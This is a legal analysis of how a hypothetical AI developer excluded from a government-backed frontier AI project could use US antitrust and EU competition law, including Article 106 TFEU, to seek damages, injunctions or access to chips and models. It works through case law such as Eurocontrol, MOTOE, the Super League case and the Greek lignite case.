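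The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (April 2025) gave expected contract values of $5.9 billion for SpaceX, $5.4 billion for ULA and $2.4 billion for Blue Origin. SpaceX was to fly 28 of the 54 missions (Defense News, 2025). The value of a second supplier became clear in 2026, when the military was investigating a fault in ULA's new Vulcan rocket. Space Systems Command moved a navigation satellite to SpaceX (*USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline, executes launch provider exchange*), and in October the Space Force reassigned six more launches (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026).

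SpaceX therefore gained through procurement law and friendly buyers what its antitrust suit had not won. An excluded AI developer should watch for government contracts, answer every notice on time, and file any challenge before bidding closes. But it should not expect the same result. The government never forbade SpaceX to build rockets, so the company could improve until buyers wanted it. A ban on frontier training would stop a developer from building the product that might change the government's mind.

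### When a developer is ready to compete

A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, meaning harm caused by the loss of competition. In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling centres sued a large company that had bought failing centres nearby and kept them open, arguing that they would have earned more if those centres had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because their loss came from continued competition. On the same reasoning, a developer could claim the profits it would have made by competing, but not the share of monopoly profits it would have received as a member of the project.

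A company that has not yet entered the market must also show that it was ready to. In *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), a promoter wanted to bring a second professional football team to Washington, but the existing team's lease gave it exclusive use of the public stadium. The appeals court looked for experience, enough money and substantial steps towards entry, such as signed contracts and the purchase of equipment. SpaceX had some of these and still lost, because it could not have performed the contracts that it complained about. Together, the two cases suggest four questions to ask about each lost opportunity:

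| Question | Established laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Could it have supplied the product when the customer needed it? | Yes, if it already sold a frontier model | Doubtful, if it has trained only small models |
| Did it have the money, staff and computing power? | Its accounts and past training runs should show this | It needs firm funding and a signed chip order |
| Had it taken real steps to win the business? | It can show existing customers and renewals | It needs bids or contracts with delivery dates |
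| Would anything lawful have kept it out anyway? | A training ban might | A training ban might, as might a customer's safety requirements |

An established laboratory should pass the test for its current products. The defendants would concentrate on the next generation of products, which might need ten times the computing power, and argue that the laboratory could not have paid for it. The laboratory's best evidence against this would be budgets and supplier contracts from before the exclusion.

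A start-up that isn't yet ready to compete is in the position SpaceX was in when it sued Boeing and Lockheed. If it has only $300 million and a clever small model, a court will probably regard its future frontier profits as speculative. Its case would be much stronger if it had reserved the chips, secured the rest of the money and found a customer, and the project had then persuaded the chipmaker to cancel the reservation. The defendants would then have caused its lack of readiness, whereas Boeing and Lockheed had not delayed the Falcon 9.

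A start-up that cannot yet prove its loss may be able to sue later. In *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Hazeltine Research* (1971), the Supreme Court said that when future damages are too speculative to prove, the four-year period for claiming them starts only once the plaintiff suffers them. But waiting is risky, because the defendants will argue that the start-up could have proved its loss earlier, and a start-up without chips may not survive four years.

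### Calculating the damages

Suppose the hypothetical developer proves that it lost three years of its $1 billion yearly profit, or $3 billion. Congress had lawfully banned frontier training outside the project, and the laboratories had unlawfully agreed with a chipmaker to cut off the developer's supply, which stopped it from selling smaller models that the ban allowed.

The court would compare what happened with what would have happened if the ban had still existed but the defendants had obeyed antitrust law. If the developer lost $3 billion and would have lost $2 billion of that because of the ban alone, the chip agreement caused the other $1 billion, and the court would triple that to award $3 billion.

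| What the evidence shows | Loss caused by the violation | Award after trebling |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, and the agreement caused the whole loss | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| The ban caused $2 billion of the loss | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| The same, but the developer earned $200 million by putting its idle staff to other work | $800 million | $2.4 billion |
| The ban alone would have kept the developer out of every sale | Nothing | Nothing |

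The last row could apply if customers bought small models only from companies that also offered a frontier model. The developer would then have lost the same $3 billion even without the chip agreement. *In re Canadian Import Antitrust Litigation* (2006) shows how a court might respond. American patients alleged that drug companies had conspired to keep cheaper medicines from Canada out of the US. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because federal law already prohibited the imports, so the law, not the alleged conspiracy, had kept them out.

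Courts require stricter proof that a violation caused a loss than of the size of that loss. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed a cinema to estimate its damages because the film distributors' wrongdoing had made an exact figure impossible. The developer could compare its profits before and after the exclusion, or compare them with those of a similar company that kept its chips. Defendants could challenge either comparison because the AI market changes so quickly. For example, a profit of $1 billion in one year is modest evidence of what a developer would have earned two years later, when its models might have been obsolete.

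### Who pays

Each company that joined an unlawful agreement is liable for the whole award. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute. If three laboratories owed a developer $3 billion, the developer could collect the full amount from the richest laboratory.

This gives each laboratory a strong reason to settle first. Courts generally subtract a settlement after trebling, so if one laboratory settled for $400 million, the other two would still face $2.6 billion. The chipmaker would face the same risk if it had joined the agreement, even if it earned little from it. A cautious supplier might therefore refuse to sign an exclusive contract unless the government ordered it to or promised to pay any judgment.

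### Court orders

A developer that is losing engineers and customers may need access to chips now more than damages in five years. To get an injunction under section 16 of the Clayton Act, it must show a threat of antitrust injury, but it does not have to quantify its loss.

The court could cancel an exclusive chip contract or stop the laboratories from enforcing an agreement not to train their own models. It could also undo a merger, since the Supreme Court held in *California v. American Stores Co.* (1990) that private plaintiffs may seek that remedy. It could not authorize the developer to do what a valid statute prohibits, and it would be reluctant to order the project to share its models, given the Supreme Court's warnings in *Trinko*. A more practical remedy would follow the FTC's launch order by requiring suppliers that belong to the project to treat outsiders equally and keep outsiders'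 secrets from the other members.

The Georgia hospital case showed that speed matters. To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. Section 16 also requires it to post a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. If a delay would cost the project hundreds of millions of dollars, the bond might be more than a start-up could raise.

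Safety and national security arguments would help the defendants most when the court weighs the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, despite possible harm to whales, because it gave great weight to the military's judgment about training. A judge might defer in the same way if Pentagon officials testified that the project was essential.

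Much would depend on how firmly the government backed the monopoly. In 1992 the FTC asked a court to stop a merger between the Army's two suppliers of tank ammunition. The Army's witness would say only that the Army did not object, and the judge blocked the merger. Kovacic suspects that clear support from the Pentagon would have changed the result. The developer should therefore ask officials early which restrictions they consider necessary. If the Pentagon wants joint training but does not care who else can buy chips, a judge could lift the limits on chip sales without opposing the Pentagon.

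## Bringing the project within EU competition law

An American court would dismiss an antitrust claim against a federal AI agency because the agency is not a "person" under the Sherman Act. EU competition law instead applies to undertakings, and a public body is an undertaking whenever it carries on an economic activity, so a European court would start with what the agency does.

### The activity test

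The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, adopted this test in *Höfner and Elser v Macrotron* (1991), a case better known for its ruling on monopolies that cannot meet demand. According to the summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, the Court classed Germany's federal employment office as an undertaking even though it had a statutory monopoly on matching workers with employers.

An activity is economic if it consists of offering goods or services on a market. Exercising public powers, such as policing, is not an economic activity. Courts look at each activity separately. Lexxion's *Undertakings May also Carry out Non-economic Activities* explains that a body with public powers for some of its work can still be an undertaking for the rest.

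It is hard to tell whether a service counts as economic when it looks commercial but supports a public task. Lexxion's *Separability of Economic from Non-economic Activities* gives the example of passports, which only a state may issue but a private company may print. Sanchez-Graells, an academic who writes on public procurement, calls the Court's decisions on this point persistently confusing. Both were criticising the Court's ruling that TenderNed, the Dutch government's website for public tenders, was non-economic even though private companies offered similar services. This uncertainty favours the project, because the developer has to prove that the competition rules apply.

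### Two cases against Eurocontrol

Eurocontrol, a treaty organisation for air traffic safety, is the closest European parallel to an AI project run under a treaty. It sued the German airline SAT in Belgium for about $3.2 million in unpaid charges on flights between 1981 and 1985. SAT replied that Eurocontrol was abusing a dominant position by charging different rates for equivalent services. The Belgian court asked the Court of Justice whether Eurocontrol was an undertaking.

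In *SAT Fluggesellschaft mbH v Eurocontrol* (1994), the Court of Justice held that EU competition law did not apply to Eurocontrol, an international air traffic control organisation. States have sovereignty over their airspace, and Eurocontrol helped them supervise it. It collected charges from airspace users on behalf of its member states, which set the rates. In the airspace it controlled directly, it had to guide every aircraft, even if the owner had not paid. The Court therefore refused to treat collecting the charges as a separate business.

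Selex, an Italian maker of air traffic systems, complained to the European Commission in 1997 about other parts of Eurocontrol's work. Eurocontrol paid companies to develop prototypes and then set technical standards for such equipment. Selex argued that the companies behind the prototypes could end up with a monopoly in practice once Eurocontrol had standardised their systems. It also objected that Eurocontrol advised national authorities on their tenders, which Selex thought gave those companies an advantage. The Commission rejected the complaint.

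The Court of Justice dismissed Selex's final appeal in *Selex Sistemi Integrati v Commission & Eurocontrol* (2009), holding that preparing and adopting technical standards were both public tasks. Eurocontrol's research was not economic either, because the organisation subsidised companies and licensed the results free of charge. Buying prototypes for that research was also non-economic, because the nature of a purchase depends on what the buyer does with the goods.

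The Court of Justice was most generous to Eurocontrol about its advice on tenders. A lower court had called the advice an economic activity because private consultants could sell it too. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the advice helped to spread Eurocontrol's safety standards, even though national authorities could do without it and air safety did not depend on it.

An AI project would rely heavily on that reasoning, because it could describe almost anything it did as connected with safety. But Eurocontrol was not selling a product in competition with Selex. The Court also accepted that developing technology can be an economic activity in other circumstances.

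### Licensing competitors

A Greek motoring club called ELPA competed with the people it regulated. Motorcycle races needed a permit, which the minister could not grant without ELPA's consent. ELPA also organised its own races and signed sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts for them. When MOTOE, another non-profit association, applied to hold races, ELPA never gave its consent, so the application failed.

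The Court of Justice's 2008 judgment favoured MOTOE. The case note *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio* recounts that the Court classed ELPA as an undertaking because of its commercial activities, although it made no profit. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had abused its position. Greek law was at fault because it created a risk of abuse by letting ELPA hold its own races without anyone's consent and decide on other organisers' races without review. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, accepted that safety could be a good reason to refuse a race.

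In 2023 the Court extended this reasoning to a licensing power that came from private rules. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, ran and marketed competitions and also required clubs to get their approval for new ones. A company that wanted to start a European Super League challenged the requirement. The Court held that such a power is an abuse of a dominant position unless transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria govern its use.

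The approval rule in Forethought's draft treaty would put the project in a similar position to ELPA, but the rule does rest on a safety criterion. The project would be much safer legally if independent reviewers applied that criterion, gave reasons, and tested the project's own training runs in the same way. If the project's sales staff could see a competitor's application, the competitor would have a strong complaint even if the refusal was correct.

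### Classifying the project's work

A lawyer for the developer would go through the project's activities one at a time:

| Activity | Economic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research that it gives away | No | Eurocontrol licensed its results free of charge |
| Research for models that it will sell | Probably | The research serves a commercial product |
| Writing safety standards under a treaty | Probably not | The Court treated Eurocontrol's standards as a public task |
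| Deciding who may train large models | Not by itself | This is a public power, but the project must not use it to protect its sales |
| Selling access to its models | Yes | It offers a service on a market |
| Buying chips | Depends on their use | A purchase has the same nature as the activity it serves |

The project would probably dispute that its model sales are an economic activity. It might say that it sells access only to customers it has screened, and that controlling access is part of its safety mission. It might also compare its fees with Eurocontrol's charges. Lexxion's *The Flexible Boundary between Economic and Non-economic Activities* notes that a fee set by law does not by itself make a service economic.

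That comparison is weak if the project behaves like a business. Eurocontrol did not set its rates and could not turn away an aircraft for not paying. A project that chose its own prices, offered discounts to large customers and cut off those who fell behind on payments would look like any other software company. If it instead supplied models only to governments, free of charge, for defence or safety testing, it might not be an undertaking.

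Chip purchases would cause the most difficulty. If the project bought a chipmaker's whole output and used 70% of it for commercial models and 30% for public research, existing cases would give little guidance on how to treat the mixed purchase. The developer should challenge the exclusivity of the contract as a whole, because the commercial share alone would be enough to shut competitors out.

### Projects based outside the EU

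Most of the likely participants are American, but EU competition law can still apply to them if they carry out an anticompetitive agreement in the EU, or if their conduct elsewhere has strong enough effects there.

The Court of Justice explained the implementation test in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988). The Commission had fined wood pulp producers in Finland, the United States and Canada for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. The producers argued that they were based outside the Community (now the EU) and had made any agreement there. The Court held that jurisdiction depends on where companies put an agreement into effect. Producers who sold to European buyers at coordinated prices had done so in Europe, whether or not they had an office there. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings for lack of evidence, but the 1988 ruling on jurisdiction still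 stands.

EU competition law would therefore apply to two American laboratories that agreed in San Francisco on prices for German customers. An agreement to deny the developer chips in Texas is harder to bring under EU law, because nobody would carry it out in Europe. The developer would have to rely on the qualified effects test, which asks whether it was foreseeable that the conduct would have immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

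Intel challenged that test after the Commission accused it of paying computer makers to avoid processors made by its competitor AMD. Part of the case concerned agreements with the Chinese company Lenovo about processors for delivery in China. Intel argued that these agreements involved too few products to have a substantial effect in Europe. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017) because the agreements were part of a wider strategy to shut AMD out of the most important sales channels. The Court held that probable effects were enough, and it considered Intel's conduct as a whole so that a company could not escape EU competition law by dividing its plan into small pieces.

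The Court of Justice confirmed both tests in 2026, in appeals by airlines that had coordinated surcharges on air freight. Mondaq's *Air Canada v Commission* reports that the Court also rejected Air Canada's argument that the Commission had to prove actual harm to competition in Europe before penalising conduct on flights from other continents.

The hypothetical developer should be able to meet the effects test. It has $800 million in annual sales in the EU, and anyone who cut off its chips could foresee that its European customers would lose a supplier. A start-up that had never sold anything in Europe would have to show that it was about to start selling there. Jurisdiction would be less useful against a project that had no customers or property in the EU, because the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine.

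### Foreign governments and treaty organisations

Jurisdiction over an American company does not extend to the American government. Under customary international law, one state's courts may not judge another state's sovereign acts, such as passing a law or refusing an export licence, though they can usually judge its commercial dealings. The developer therefore could not challenge an American training ban in a German court, but it might be able to sue over a US agency's contract to supply a Frankfurt bank. Even if it won, it could have trouble enforcing the judgment, because separate rules protect much of a state's property from seizure.

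Private companies that work for a foreign state have less protection. In 2006 a ferry registered in Panama sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued two Italian companies that had inspected and certified the ship on Panama's behalf. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that immunity did not prevent an Italian court from hearing the case unless the companies had used public powers. It indicated that checking a ship for a fee, against rules written by others, did not involve such powers. A laboratory that ran safety tests for the US government would have similar trouble claiming immunity.

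The position of treaty organisations is less settled. In the airline's case, Eurocontrol argued that the Court of Justice had no authority over an international organisation, and the Court replied that this concerned the merits, not its jurisdiction. The Advocate General, according to vLex's *SAT Fluggesellschaft m.b.H. v European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation*, thought such organisations had only limited immunity, generally for typical exercises of state power. Eurocontrol raised immunity again in the Selex case. The Court ruled the plea inadmissible because accepting it would have undermined the Commission's decision, which Eurocontrol was in court to support.

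The founders of an AI project could write an immunity into their treaty, as Intelsat's founders did. But Germany and the Netherlands could not use it to escape their duties under EU law, because Article 351 of the TFEU protects only treaties that a Member State made before joining. If a German court had to choose between an immunity clause and the competition articles, it would probably refer the question to the Court of Justice.

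### Conduct that a government requires

A company may also argue that a government left it no choice. The leading case on this defence concerns a consortium of Italian match makers. In 1923 Italy gave the consortium the exclusive right to make and sell matches for the Italian market. Membership was compulsory, the finance ministry set the price, and a committee divided production among the members. Italy later relaxed the scheme, and its competition authority concluded that membership had been voluntary since 1994.

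A German manufacturer complained that it had difficulty distributing its matches in Italy. In 2000 the authority found that both the Italian legislation and the match producers' own conduct had broken EU law. The consortium appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice what the authority was allowed to do.

Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), companies' liability depends on how much choice national law leaves them. If the law requires them to restrict competition and leaves them no choice, they are not liable for obeying it. This protects them against claims by competitors as well as penalties from public authorities, so an excluded developer could not recover damages for the period the protection covers. If the law only encourages the restriction or makes it easier, the companies are liable from the start, though the authority should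 take the law into account when it sets a fine.

The match manufacturers seemed to have had some choice. They could not compete on price, but the Court of Justice noted that companies can compete in other ways. The law did not say how to divide up production. Four of the committee's five members represented manufacturers and could outvote the official who chaired it. The authority had also found that consortium members swapped quotas, and that the consortium's deal with Swedish Match, a large foreign competitor, kept that company from selling directly in Italy. The Court left the final assessment to the Italian court.

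Under the ruling, national courts and authorities must also disapply a law that conflicts with the EU competition rules, deciding the case as if it did not exist. Once an authority's decision to disapply the law is final, the companies can no longer use the law as a defence, and the authority can penalise their later conduct.

American law is more lenient toward state monopolies. Under *Parker v. Brown* and later cases, a state can protect private companies from antitrust liability if it clearly permits their conduct and supervises them. In the EU, such permission is not a defence, and the conflicting national law is set aside. However, plaintiffs who defeat an immunity in the US can claim for past losses, while plaintiffs in the EU cannot claim for losses that the national law made unavoidable.

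Suppose a German statute required the country's laboratories to join the project and let a committee of them allocate capacity at a public computing centre. The laboratories would not be liable for joining. They would be liable if the committee gave nothing to the hypothetical developer and the statute did not specify whom to refuse. A competition authority could also disapply the part of the statute that let them allocate the capacity.

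The duty to disapply covers only laws that require or favour anticompetitive agreements, reinforce their effects, or hand economic decisions to private companies. In a 1993 case about insurance agents, the Court held that a state does not break the rule against such laws merely by restricting competition through its own legislation. If the German parliament banned frontier training without any agreement between laboratories, the developer would need a different argument, such as one based on Article 106.

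Permission from a foreign government does not help companies either. The American pulp producers pointed out that a 1918 statute exempted export cartels from US antitrust law. The Court of Justice answered that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both legal systems. On that reasoning, the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress in 2026 would not protect them in Europe.

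If US law directly prohibited a chipmaker from supplying the developer, the chipmaker could argue that it had made no choice of its own, and no European authority could disapply the American statute. In the wood pulp case, the Court did not decide whether the EU must refrain from applying its competition law when a company faces contradictory orders. Airlines raised a "state coercion" defence in the air freight litigation, according to Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*, but the only appeal that even partly succeeded concerned the calculation of a fine. A company that relies on this defence should therefore be able to produce the order and show that it covered the exact conduct at issue.

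### Complaining to a competition authority

An excluded developer's cheapest option is to complain to the Commission, which can inspect offices, demand documents, order companies to stop an infringement and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover. The developer would get none of the fine, but it could use the decision in a later claim for damages. The Commission does not have to pursue every complaint, but the developer can challenge a rejection in the EU's General Court.

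EU competition enforcement can be extremely slow, and a developer without chips could go out of business long before a case ends. The Commission took more than six years to reject Selex's complaint, and Selex lost its final appeal five years after that. AMD complained about Intel in October 2000, and the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009. The General Court annulled that fine in 2022 after the Court of Justice had sent the case back. The air freight proceedings lasted 20 years from the first raids (Monckton Chambers, *Court of Justice of the EU brings down the final curtain*, 2026).

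In such emergencies, the Commission can impose interim measures, ordering a company to stop its conduct during an investigation. There must appear to be an infringement, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The developer's own collapse would matter only if it harmed competition more widely, which is easier to show in a market with few suppliers. The developer can ask for interim measures but has no right to them.

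The Commission has rarely used this power. In 2019 it ordered the chip company Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in contracts with six makers of television boxes and modems, its first such order in 18 years. The order is a useful precedent for a developer facing exclusive chip contracts. National competition authorities have similar powers and may be quicker. In December 2025, while still investigating Meta, Italy's authority ordered it to suspend terms that kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

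### Damages in national courts

A developer can also sue in a national court without waiting for a competition authority to act, and the court can grant an injunction and award compensation. The right to compensation comes from the treaty. In the Court of Justice's *Vincenzo Manfredi and Others v Lloyd Adriatico Assicurazioni SpA and Others* (2006), Italian motorists claimed that an unlawful agreement between insurers had raised their premiums, and the Court confirmed that anyone harmed by such an agreement can claim compensation. A 2014 directive entitles claimants to compensation for actual loss and lost profit, plus interest, but rules out punitive or multiple damages.

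If the hypothetical developer earns the same rate of profit everywhere, a fifth of its profit, or $200 million a year, comes from the EU. If a chip agreement eliminated this profit for three years, the developer would be entitled to $600 million plus interest. An American court would triple the $600 million to $1.8 billion, but only if the claim for lost European sales met the limits American law places on claims about foreign trade. The developer could not collect twice for the same loss.

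Some European rules are more favourable to claimants. Claimants have at least five years to sue, and the period does not begin until the infringement has ended. It stops running while an authority investigates. Courts presume that a cartel caused harm, although the defendants can rebut this and the claimant must still show how much it lost. In many countries, however, a claimant that loses must pay the other side's legal costs, which can deter a start-up from suing.

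As in the United States, each member of a cartel is generally liable for the whole loss. But a European defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others, so the pressure to settle first is weaker.

The developer must also find a court with jurisdiction over the defendant, which may be possible through an American laboratory's European subsidiary. In 2021 the Court of Justice allowed a Spanish truck buyer to sue Daimler's Spanish subsidiary over a cartel in which Daimler had taken part. The subsidiary could be liable because it formed a single undertaking with Daimler and sold the products that the cartel concerned. A Dublin subsidiary that sold the project's models could be liable on the same basis, but one that only did unrelated research probably could not.

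If the law is unclear, the national court can refer a question to the Court of Justice, which usually adds more than a year to the case. The question about Eurocontrol took 16 months and the one about matches took 28. The developer should therefore ask the national court for an injunction before the court makes the reference, because the court can protect the developer's chip supply while it waits for the answer.

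## Attacking an exclusive right under Article 106 TFEU

An excluded developer would need Article 106(1) TFEU to challenge a German training ban that involved no agreement between laboratories. Article 106(1) covers state measures in favour of public undertakings and undertakings with exclusive rights, so the project would have to count as an undertaking. It probably would if it sold its models.

A developer relying on Article 106(1) must also identify another treaty rule that the state's measure conflicts with. For a monopoly, the usual choice is Article 102, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Together, the two articles prohibit a government from using its laws to give a company an advantage that a dominant company could get for itself only by abusing its position.

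### Why granting a monopoly is lawful

The Court of Justice set out the basic rule in *Klaus Höfner and Fritz Elser v Macrotron GmbH* (1991). A company with a legal monopoly across a Member State may well be dominant in a substantial part of the internal market, but creating that dominance is not in itself unlawful. Under that rule, the state breaches Article 106 only if the company cannot use its exclusive right without abusing its position. Later judgments also cover rights that are liable to lead the company into abuse.

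Panero Rivas, a competition lawyer, sets out the conditions for a breach. The company must be dominant in a substantial part of the internal market. The state's measure must lead the company to abuse that dominance, be capable of leading it to do so, or have the same effects as an abuse. Those effects must also be capable of influencing trade between Member States, which would be easy to show for AI models sold online across Europe.

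A developer would therefore lose if it complained only that Germany had given the monopoly to someone else. It would have to find a fault in how Germany designed the monopoly.

### A monopolist that cannot meet demand

Höfner and Elser were recruitment consultants who found a candidate for sales director at Macrotron, a Munich company. Macrotron decided not to hire him and refused to pay their fee. German law reserved job placement for the Federal Employment Office, and a contract that broke this rule was void. The office had opened its own agency for executives in 1954, but it tolerated private consultants because they met a demand.

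The Court of Justice held that a state breaches Article 106(1) if its monopolist is clearly unable to meet demand and the law prevents private companies from meeting it. The consultants did not have to show that the monopoly had already affected trade between Member States. They also did not have to sue Germany, because the question arose in an ordinary dispute over an unpaid bill.

Suppose the project could serve only 60% of the European businesses that wanted a frontier model, and the others had to wait nine months. If the hypothetical developer had idle computers, it would have a strong argument that the ban was unlawful. It should collect customers' written requests and the project's replies, since a general complaint that AI is scarce would not show that the project was clearly unable to meet demand.

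The argument is harder if the project deliberately limits its sales, for example during a pause. A government would say the project could meet demand but had good reason not to. The developer could answer that Article 102 mentions limiting supply to the detriment of consumers, whatever the motive. The result would then depend on whether safety justified the limit.

### A monopolist that approves its competitors' products

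Belgium's state telephone company, RTT, ran the public network, sold telephones, and decided which other telephones customers could connect. GB-Inno-BM, a retailer, sold cheaper telephones without telling customers that RTT had not approved them, and RTT went to court to stop it.

In *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (1991), RTT argued that nobody had shown it using its approval power unfairly. The Court of Justice rejected this defence, holding that a state may not put a company in a position that the company could not reach by its own conduct without breaking Article 102. A dominant telephone company would abuse its position if it took control of its competitors' access to the market, so Belgium could not give RTT that control by law. The network needed technical standards, but an independent body could have applied them.

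*Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988) called for transparent technical specifications and approval procedures for telephone equipment, and required states to separate the approval of equipment from its sale.

A monopolist can have a similar conflict of interest when it supplies its competitors. *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 5 December 2013* discusses an Italian case about a dock company that competed with other port businesses and had the exclusive right to supply them with temporary workers. It could therefore overcharge them or send them unsuitable workers. The Court of Justice found the arrangement unlawful without requiring proof that the company had done either.

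An AI project could face the same objection if Germany made it the only supplier of large computing clusters to smaller developers. The project could give its own product team the fastest machines and rent out the unreliable ones. A smaller developer would not have to wait for this to happen before challenging the law.

### The Greek lignite case

Greece's Public Power Corporation (PPC, or DEI in Greek) had a monopoly on electricity until the country began opening the market in 2001. The state still owned just over half of the company. PPC owned every Greek power station that burned lignite, a soft brown coal that was the country's cheapest fuel for generating electricity.

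Greece had about 4,590 million tonnes of lignite. Wathelet records that the state had given PPC the rights to about 2,200 million tonnes, or 48% of the total. Private parties held about 300 million tonnes, and nobody had rights to the remaining 2,000 million. PPC held 91% of the public deposits for which Greece had granted rights. It had more than 97% of the lignite supply market and 85% of the wholesale electricity market.

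Competitors had asked for lignite, but Greece had not given them rights to any significant deposit. After a complaint in 2003, the Commission decided in March 2008 that Greece had breached Article 106(1) together with Article 102 by keeping cheap fuel for PPC, which helped PPC stay dominant in a market that was supposed to be open.

PPC challenged the decision and won in the EU's General Court in 2012. The court accepted that PPC had an advantage, but held that the Commission had not identified any abuse that PPC had committed or might commit. Greece, not PPC, had refused to allocate the remaining lignite. In the electricity market, PPC sold through a compulsory daily exchange under the same rules as its competitors.

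The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice. PPC and Greece accused it of turning Article 106(1) into a free-standing rule against state advantages. They also pointed out that competitors made money by burning gas, and that lignite power stations cost more to build. Advocate General Wathelet sided with the Commission. He thought Article 106(1) would add very little to Article 102 if the Commission always had to prove abusive conduct by the company.

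The Court of Justice agreed in July 2014. According to Sanchez-Graells's *CJEU fuels joint application of Arts 102 & 106(1) TFEU*, the Court held that the Commission only had to identify an actual or potential anticompetitive consequence of the state's measure. A state can breach the treaty by creating unequal conditions that let a privileged company maintain, strengthen or extend its dominance over another market, and the Commission does not have to find a separate abuse by the company. The General Court reconsidered the case and upheld the Commission's decision in December 2016.

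The General Court's first ruling had some merit, because every exclusive right creates unequal opportunity, and a test based only on inequality would make every monopoly unlawful. The Court of Justice avoided that result by focusing on the effect in another market and letting the state offer an objective justification. Sanchez-Graells welcomed the judgment and thought it could lead to much stronger enforcement. Panero Rivas was less sure, because the Commission had recently been reluctant to use Article 106.

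For an AI project, frontier models could be the equivalent of lignite. If Germany let only the project train them, the project could use them to make better coding assistants or medical software than anyone else. Competitors would have to build their products with weaker models, even though Germany might say that the market for such products was open to all. The developer would have a better case over those products than over frontier training itself, because Germany may in principle reserve one market for one company.

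In 2008 Slovakia gave its national post office the sole right to deliver hybrid mail, which customers send electronically and an operator prints. Private companies were already delivering it, so this closed an open market. The Commission found a breach the same year, and the General Court upheld that decision in 2015. A ban on frontier training would also remove existing competitors, so the developer should document its European customers and investments before any ban takes effect.

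### What Greece had to do

The Greek remedy changed several times. The Electricity Forum's *EU tells Greece to open up lignite access* reports that in 2008 the Commission wanted competitors to have access to at least 40% of the available lignite. Greece proposed measures that the Commission made binding in 2009, but Greece never carried them out. In 2018 it promised to make PPC sell some of its lignite power stations, but that sale never took place either.

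By 2021 Greece was planning to close the stations, so there was little point in selling them. The European Commission's *Commission approves Greek measures to increase access to electricity for PPC's competitors* (2021) describes a remedy based on electricity instead of fuel. PPC had to sell electricity on exchanges, three months' supply at a time, which gave competitors a stable price. Ashurst, a law firm, puts the amount at 40% to 50% of PPC's lignite output in the same quarter of the previous year. PPC could generate this electricity from any fuel.

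PPC completed the sales in 2023, according to the Greek business news site ot.gr (2023). That was 15 years after the Commission's decision and 20 years after the complaint. Competitors eventually got electricity, but by then Greece was phasing out the fuel they had originally wanted.

A comparable order against an AI project might require the project to sell competitors access to its models in bulk, on terms that let them build their own products. The hypothetical developer could then keep selling software to its European customers. But it would still have no right to train a frontier model, and it would depend on its main competitor for the most important part of its product.

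### Complaining about a government

Panero Rivas points out that if the Commission refuses to act against a state under Article 106(3), the complainant cannot challenge the refusal in court, a risk that complaints about companies do not carry. Panero Rivas thinks the courts should reconsider this rule because decisions against governments are politically difficult and the rule gives the Commission an easy way to avoid them.

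The developer should therefore also go to a national court. Articles 102 and 106(1) give it rights that the court must protect, if necessary by refusing to apply the German ban. The developer might bring a case against the regulator that enforces the ban, or use Article 106 as a defence if a customer refused to pay, arguing that their contract was illegal.

The excluded developer could also claim damages from Germany. Under *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), a state must compensate people for a breach of EU law if the rule was meant to give them rights, the breach was sufficiently serious and it directly caused their loss. If the developer made $200 million a year in profit in the EU, a quarter of it in Germany, two years of exclusion would cost it $100 million. But a court might excuse the breach as a mistake about a new kind of monopoly, in which case the developer would get the ban set aside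 but receive no damages.

### Rules for a body that licenses competitors

If a Member State's own law gave the project the approval power in Forethought's draft treaty, the developer could rely on *GB-Inno* and the Super League case.

That dispute began in April 2021, when twelve leading European clubs announced the new league. UEFA and FIFA threatened to exclude the clubs and their players from other competitions. The company set up to run the league sued in Madrid, and the Spanish court referred questions to the Court of Justice.

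In *European Superleague Company* (Case C-333/21, 2023), the Court of Justice accepted that football could have a system of prior approval, as long as substantive criteria and detailed procedural rules governed it. Weatherill (2024), an Oxford law professor, explains that the criteria must be clear and precise enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and must allow effective review. Any sanctions must meet similar standards.

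These requirements are demanding, but a careful project could meet most of them:

| Requirement | A rule that would probably pass | A rule that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria, known in advance | A licence if the model stays below a stated score on tests of its ability to automate AI research | A licence if the run is "consistent with the project's mission" |
| Equal treatment | The project's own runs face the same tests | Only outsiders are tested |
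| Fair procedure | A deadline, a hearing and written reasons | No deadline and no reasons |
| Effective review | A court or independent panel can see the evidence and reverse a refusal | The project's board hears the appeal |
| Proportionate sanctions | A fine that reflects the size and danger of the run | Customers of an unlicensed developer lose access to every project model |

The project could publish what it measures and the score that a model must not exceed, but show the test questions only to independent reviewers, since publishing them all would make the tests easier to cheat on. A criterion that no one yet knows how to measure would be a bigger problem. If experts could not agree on whether a model was learning to automate AI research, for example, the project could refuse almost any application.

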